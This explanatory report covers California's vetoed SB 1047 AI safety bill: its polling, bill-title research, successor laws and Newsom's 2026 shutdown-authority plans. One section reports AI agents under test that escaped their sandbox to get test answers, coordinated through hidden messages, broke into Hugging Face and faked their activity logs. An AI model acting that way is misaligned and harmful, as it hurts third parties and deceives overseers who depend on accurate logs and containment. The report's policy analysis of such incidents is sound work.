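At least seven polls asked about the bill between May and September 2024, and support ranged from 28 to 78 percent. Most came from organizations with a stake in the result. The Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated Action Fund sponsored the bill, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Economic Security Project Action, another sponsor, commissioned a national YouGov poll and reported the results in *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce was behind a poll by Bold Decision, although Rosenblatt's memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), does not name a client. AIPI ran three polls by itself, including those in its *New Poll* and *Poll*. It wrote the questions for a fourth with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had attacked the bill in February, and reported the results in *2.5x More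 Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Dates in 2024 | Pollster | People asked | What the question called the bill | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | David Binder Research | 800 likely California voters | "The proposal" | 77% |
| July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | "Senate Bill 1047" | 59% |
| August 4–5 | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | Probably "Senate Bill 1047" | 65% |
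| August 9–12 | Bold Decision | 1,005 likely California voters | "SB 1047" | 28% |
| August, third AIPI poll | AIPI | Californians | "Senate Bill 1047" | About 70% |
| September 11–13 | YouGov | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | A "bill", with no number or title | 78% |
| September 13–14 | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | "SB 1047" and the full title | 62% |

The two highest results came from nearly identical questions. Binder and YouGov both described a rule requiring companies that build "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" to test them for safety risks before release. If a test showed that a system could help shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or be held accountable by the Attorney General. Neither question included an argument against the bill. The results were one percentage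 point apart, even though one poll covered California in May and the other covered the whole country in September, after Wiener had rewritten much of the bill.

Neither group of respondents saw the bill's number, but the sponsors used it afterward to describe the results. The 80% in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) comes from a second question, which asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill and had no "not sure" option. In their statement after the veto, the sponsors listed "77% of California voters" in the coalition behind SB 1047, apparently the Binder figure from May.

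Bold Decision asked about the bill very differently. Earlier in the survey, it had told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. Its question on the bill then described a new state agency and fines of tens of millions of dollars for "small startup companies" that "don't implement orders from state bureaucrats", and added that companies might leave the state. It gave no argument in favor of the bill. The agency was still in the bill then, but few small startups could have reached the $100 million threshold. In this poll, 46 percent opposed the bill and 26 percent were neutral. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covered the bill, called it a "push poll", one designed to move opinion rather than measure it, in the headline of *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (2024).

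AIPI's question gave arguments from both sides, though it also came from an organization that wanted regulation. AIPI's August 4–5 poll ended four days before Bold Decision's began. Both polls surveyed California voters online and probably used the bill's number, yet support differed by 37 points. The name can't account for that gap. The polls' descriptions of the bill probably account for most of it, along with earlier questions and some differences in who took part.

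Only the question that AIPI wrote with Ball gave the official title. It described safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General, then gave the opponents' case about open-source AI and the supporters' case about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Support was 62 percent and opposition 25 percent, within the range of AIPI's three other polls. This is only weak evidence that "Safe and Secure Innovation" won nobody over, because the description had changed too, and its less flattering account of the bill could have offset a small boost from the title.

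To measure the effect of the title, a pollster would have to give everyone the same description, randomly show half of them the title and the other half only the number, and compare the answers. No published poll on SB 1047 did this. Even with this design, a small effect would be hard to detect. AIPI's September sample had a margin of error of 3.5 points. If AIPI had split it in two, each half would have had a margin of about 5 points and the difference between them a margin of about 7, so the pollster would probably have missed a three-point rise in support caused by the title.

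### Experiments on bill titles

In *Manipulating Public Law Favorability*, Brian Christopher Jones (2013) surveyed undergraduates at the University of Stirling in Scotland about bills with five types of short title. Students rated bills with "evocative" titles more favorably than bills with "descriptive/technical" ones, and Jones concluded that naming may play a "small but significant part" in how people judge a law. Most students were satisfied with a short description and did not want more explanation, and a notable number supported a bill because they liked the "sound of it". The survey was exploratory and covered students at one university, so it is better evidence that titles can matter than of how much they matter to voters.

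Jones had tried something similar as a graduate student at George Mason University, testing real and invented bill names on several hundred students. According to The Village Voice's *PATRIOT Act, Megan's Law*, one invented name attached Rudy Giuliani, the former mayor of New York, to a real anti-terrorism bill. This made the results harder to interpret, presumably because the students had opinions about Giuliani as well as the bill.

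In a larger study of Americans, Sheppard, Moshirnia and Sullivan (2022) compared acronyms, victims' names, sponsors' names and generic titles. They measured how much people liked and remembered the laws, and whether political ideology changed the effect. They wrote that nobody had studied this among Americans before, which overlooks Jones's thesis. According to a later article, *We Give Laws a Bad Name*, their main result was that laws with fitting acronyms were easier to remember and, in some circumstances, more popular. The later article also tested misleading acronyms.

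In experiments on laws named after victims, as in the SB 1047 polls, the effect of the name is hard to separate from the effect of the information presented with it. PsyPost's *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims* describes a study that began with 112 university students, who read part of a real bill to limit solitary confinement in juvenile detention. The researchers looked at the effect of presenting a bill with a victim's name and story. If support rises, the story may account for most of the increase.

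Wiener's title doesn't fit neatly into any of these experiments. "Safe and Secure Innovation" is evocative in Jones's sense, but "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models" is technical, and there is no acronym to remember. None of these studies is known to have compared a title with a bare number, which is the comparison that matters most for this bill. The title could also have affected only people who saw it, and many who heard about the bill in 2024 probably never did.

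## What "SB 1047" has stood for since the veto, 2025–2026

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower AI safety bill by the same senator. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) gives its short title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the number most people use, SB 53. The title includes "Frontier Artificial Intelligence", as SB 1047's did, but not "Safe and Secure Innovation".

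### Later laws and their names

"Transparency" describes SB 53 fairly well. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" on how it approaches high-risk situations, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue is more than $500 million. These companies must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. The digest shortens the act's title to "TFAIA".

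Much of SB 1047 is still recognizable in the new law under other names.

| SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Frontier model | Keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the $100 million cost test |
| Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Raises the damage threshold from $500 million to more than $1 billion, and replaces "mass casualties" with death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
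| Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Applies to companies with high revenue |
| Artificial intelligence safety incident | Critical safety incident | Allows 15 days for a report instead of 72 hours |
| Full shutdown | None | Dropped |
| Annual independent audit | None | Dropped |
| CalCompute | CalCompute | Moves the deadline for a framework from January 2026 to January 2027 |

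SB 53 also has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Unlike SB 1047, it defines "frontier model".

Senator Scott Wiener came closest to explaining the new name in July 2025. His press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that would make SB 53 a "first-in-the-nation transparency requirement". The amendments followed the "trust, but verify" approach of a working group that Newsom had convened after the veto. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent critic of SB 1047. So the name matched advice the governor had asked for. Wiener doesn't seem to have said publicly why the name left out "innovation".

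The word survived further down, in the CalCompute section. The State of California's listing, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, describes a framework for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The phrase comes from SB 1047's final text, and in both measures the passage then mentions fostering innovation that benefits the public.

SB 53 got narrower as it moved through the legislature. Early versions still included independent audits, starting in 2030. By September 2025, the bill no longer included them, and its revenue threshold for a large developer had risen from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). An earlier analysis by the same committee (2025) had described whistleblower protection for contractors as well as employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion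 of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments limited who qualified.

The title of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, brings back "safety" and, unlike Wiener's, makes a usable acronym. "Education" may be there mainly for the acronym, since the duties fall on AI developers. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 is. It required a safety and security protocol, defined "critical harm" and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. From January 1, 2027, developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), the same deadline as in SB 1047.

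A 2026 Illinois law, which lawyers and reporters cite as SB 315, brought back independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Ziosi 2026), credits that law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This is reasonable for the laws as signed. But New York's bill had taken much of its vocabulary from the vetoed SB 1047 and was under debate before Wiener added the transparency provisions to SB 53.

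### What people mean by the number

Some people use "SB 1047" to refer to the bill's provisions. In September 2026, Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the bill would have allowed California to start setting up mandatory audits. Two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told the same site that they did not regret doing so, and Khanna repeated that regulation belonged at the federal level. But memories of the text have become less precise. Zeff (2025) wrote in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* that the bill would have made companies liable for the potential harms of their systems. Under the final text, companies would have faced penalties for breaking the bill's rules, a narrower kind of liability.

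For others, "SB 1047" stands for the political fight of 2024. Zeff recalled a year later that a San Francisco house popular with AI programmers had thrown an "SB 1047 Veto Party" soon after the veto. Senator Wiener, who was on the losing side, told Mission Local in September 2026, "We were called 'doomers' and 'decels'" ("decels" are people who want to slow technology down). In July 2025 MultiState, which tracks state legislation, ran the headline *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. MultiState (2025) later described SB 1047 as a bill that had drawn "a massive amount of media and lobbying attention".

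The number has also come to mean a type of law that goes beyond disclosure. When Newsom's working group published its final report in June 2025, Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms* carried a press account saying that the report "steers clear" of SB 1047's more divisive provisions, such as the kill switch. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, citing "lessons learned" from SB 1047 and preferring disclosure to the earlier bill's technical mandates. A year later, a former OpenAI employee used the number in much the same way but favorably, telling Mission Local that SB 1047 "would have sped up state AI policy by about two years".

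This last use makes the bill sound stricter than it was. SB 1047 would have banned some releases, which no disclosure law does, but it left developers to write their own safety plans, and much of what it required them to give the state was information.

### The OpenAI hack under two definitions

The comparison between the two measures gained a real example in late July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their sandbox, a closed computing environment, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mission Local, the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. About 1,200 of them found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own models.

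Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's emergency services office, told legislators on August 10 that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the hack, because it "did not meet the threshold". A month later, Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have applied to the incident if Newsom had signed it. Wiener's claim is plausible, but the wording of the bills makes it less certain than it sounds.

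SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

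Nobody has reported an injury from the hack or damage near $1 billion, which rules out everything except deception. Faked logs look like an attempt to get around monitoring. The law exempts deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so the exception probably doesn't apply. The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Snow's office evidently thought it did not. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

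SB 1047 defined an artificial intelligence safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways. Two fit the OpenAI case easily. One was autonomous behavior by a covered model that no user had requested, and nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The other was the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and the sandbox had failed to contain hundreds of agents. The remaining two, theft or escape of the weights and unauthorized use to cause critical harm, fit less well. OpenAI's models very probably counted as covered models, although companies seldom publish the computing power and cost figures needed to confirm this.

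The remaining question is whether the hack "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. The bill did not require such a harm to occur, but the incident had to make one more likely. Wiener could argue that agents able to organize an attack on one company, unprompted, might do the same to a hospital or a power grid. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the hack revealed an existing danger without increasing it. New York's legislators seem to have noticed this problem. Their June 2025 text covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", which would include an incident that only revealed the danger.

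SB 1047 was therefore more likely than SB 53 to require a report, since it had a lower damage threshold, did not require an injury for loss of control and made no exception for evaluations. But both definitions depend on someone's judgment of how relevant an incident is to the risk of a future disaster. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General and then the courts would have made that judgment. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the hack and sued OpenAI in November 2026, which suggests he might have read the definition broadly.

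The deadlines also differ. If OpenAI had recognized the incident on July 13, the last day that outside investigators examined, a report would have been due on July 16 under SB 1047 and on July 28 under SB 53, had SB 53 applied. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, so the SB 1047 deadline could have been much earlier, depending on what the company knew at the time. The investigators, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

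It is harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. Its ban on risky releases did not apply to training or evaluation, and the agents escaped during an evaluation. Its security requirements did apply before release, and annual compliance audits would have begun in 2026, but they might not have caught a weak sandbox.

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that California had weakened a duty to report hacking incidents. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed both of Wiener's bills, asked the state to close part of the gap in SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to include "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's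 confidential information. This wording closely describes the Hugging Face hack and requires neither an injury nor a catastrophic risk.

Newsom's office did not concede that the veto was a mistake. A spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

### Newsom and the kill switch

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by November 16. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* for CalMatters, noted that some of the order's ideas came from the bill the governor had vetoed. Newsom wanted advice on a kill switch, outside evaluation of models, independent checks on companies' safety frameworks, and reports of "a range of loss-of-control incidents". CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) made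 clear that the order did not itself require a kill switch.

In 2024 critics used the name "kill switch" against SB 1047. In 2026 Newsom's office put it in a headline in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), which named four outside advisers. By November the office preferred a more official term, "emergency shutdown authority". *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the recommendations on November 18 and listed that authority first among the new proposals. Reporters kept the nickname, as in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch*, a CalMatters story that Lost Coast Outpost (2026) reprinted and that describes the proposals in more detail.

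| Subject | SB 1047, final text | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | The developer writes its own protocol | The state sets baseline standards for all AI developers |
| Outside checks | An annual audit, by an auditor the developer hires | Testing by state-licensed auditors during training, development and deployment; the state might assign the work |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours |
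| Shutdown | The developer must be able to do it and decides when | The developer must be able to do it, and the state could order it in an emergency |
| AI that designs its own successor | No specific rule | The state could cap its development and use |
| CalCompute | A framework, if the budget paid for one | Funding from a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors |

In most of these respects the recommendations go further than the bill Newsom rejected. The term "kill switch" also fits them better than it fit the bill, because the state would have some control over a shutdown. Standards for "all AI developers" would address the veto message's complaint about dangerous small models, but they could also revive the worries about startups that Wiener had tried to calm with the $100 million threshold. Much would depend on how demanding the baseline was for a small company.

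Several safety groups praised the plan. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, as saying the plan takes "the challenge of the moment seriously". Anthropic said it was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation.

The recommendations would give the state only standby authority to limit "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor, and they advise against imposing a cap immediately. AI Special Session's *Newsom* calls for more, arguing that by the time the danger is clear it may be too late. Newsroom America reports that Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI noted "a ban on recursive self-improvement", but the recommendations do not go that far.

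*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI article for risk managers, objected that nobody had defined what evidence would justify a shutdown order under the plan's emergency power. But the article relied on summaries of the plan, and Bullock described the full report's guidance on shutdown authority as detailed. Any bill would still have to specify who may declare an emergency and on what grounds.

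The governor's office now describes safety and innovation much as SB 1047's supporters did. In a May 2026 order on AI and the workforce, the Governor of California (2026) declared innovation and economic growth "fully compatible with common sense guardrails". Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and one of the four advisers, said in September that "innovation and safety go hand in hand", nearly word for word Wiener's slogan from August 2024. In November Nick Maduros, who heads the Government Operations Agency, called them "two sides of the same coin". Newsom's veto message had warned that the bill could curtail innovation but did not say safety rules and innovation were incompatible, so the change is as much in emphasis as in principle.

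As of December 5, 2026, no legislation has followed. Newsom, who leaves office in January, said in late November that he was "ready to go" on new laws but needed legislative leaders to agree before calling a special session, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that at the start of December he was planning another executive order, which would let agencies prepare for AI safety laws before the legislature passes them. Legislators return on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them from January to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

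Someone other than Wiener will have to write that bill, because San Francisco voters elected him to Congress in November, as The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported. He won the seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047.
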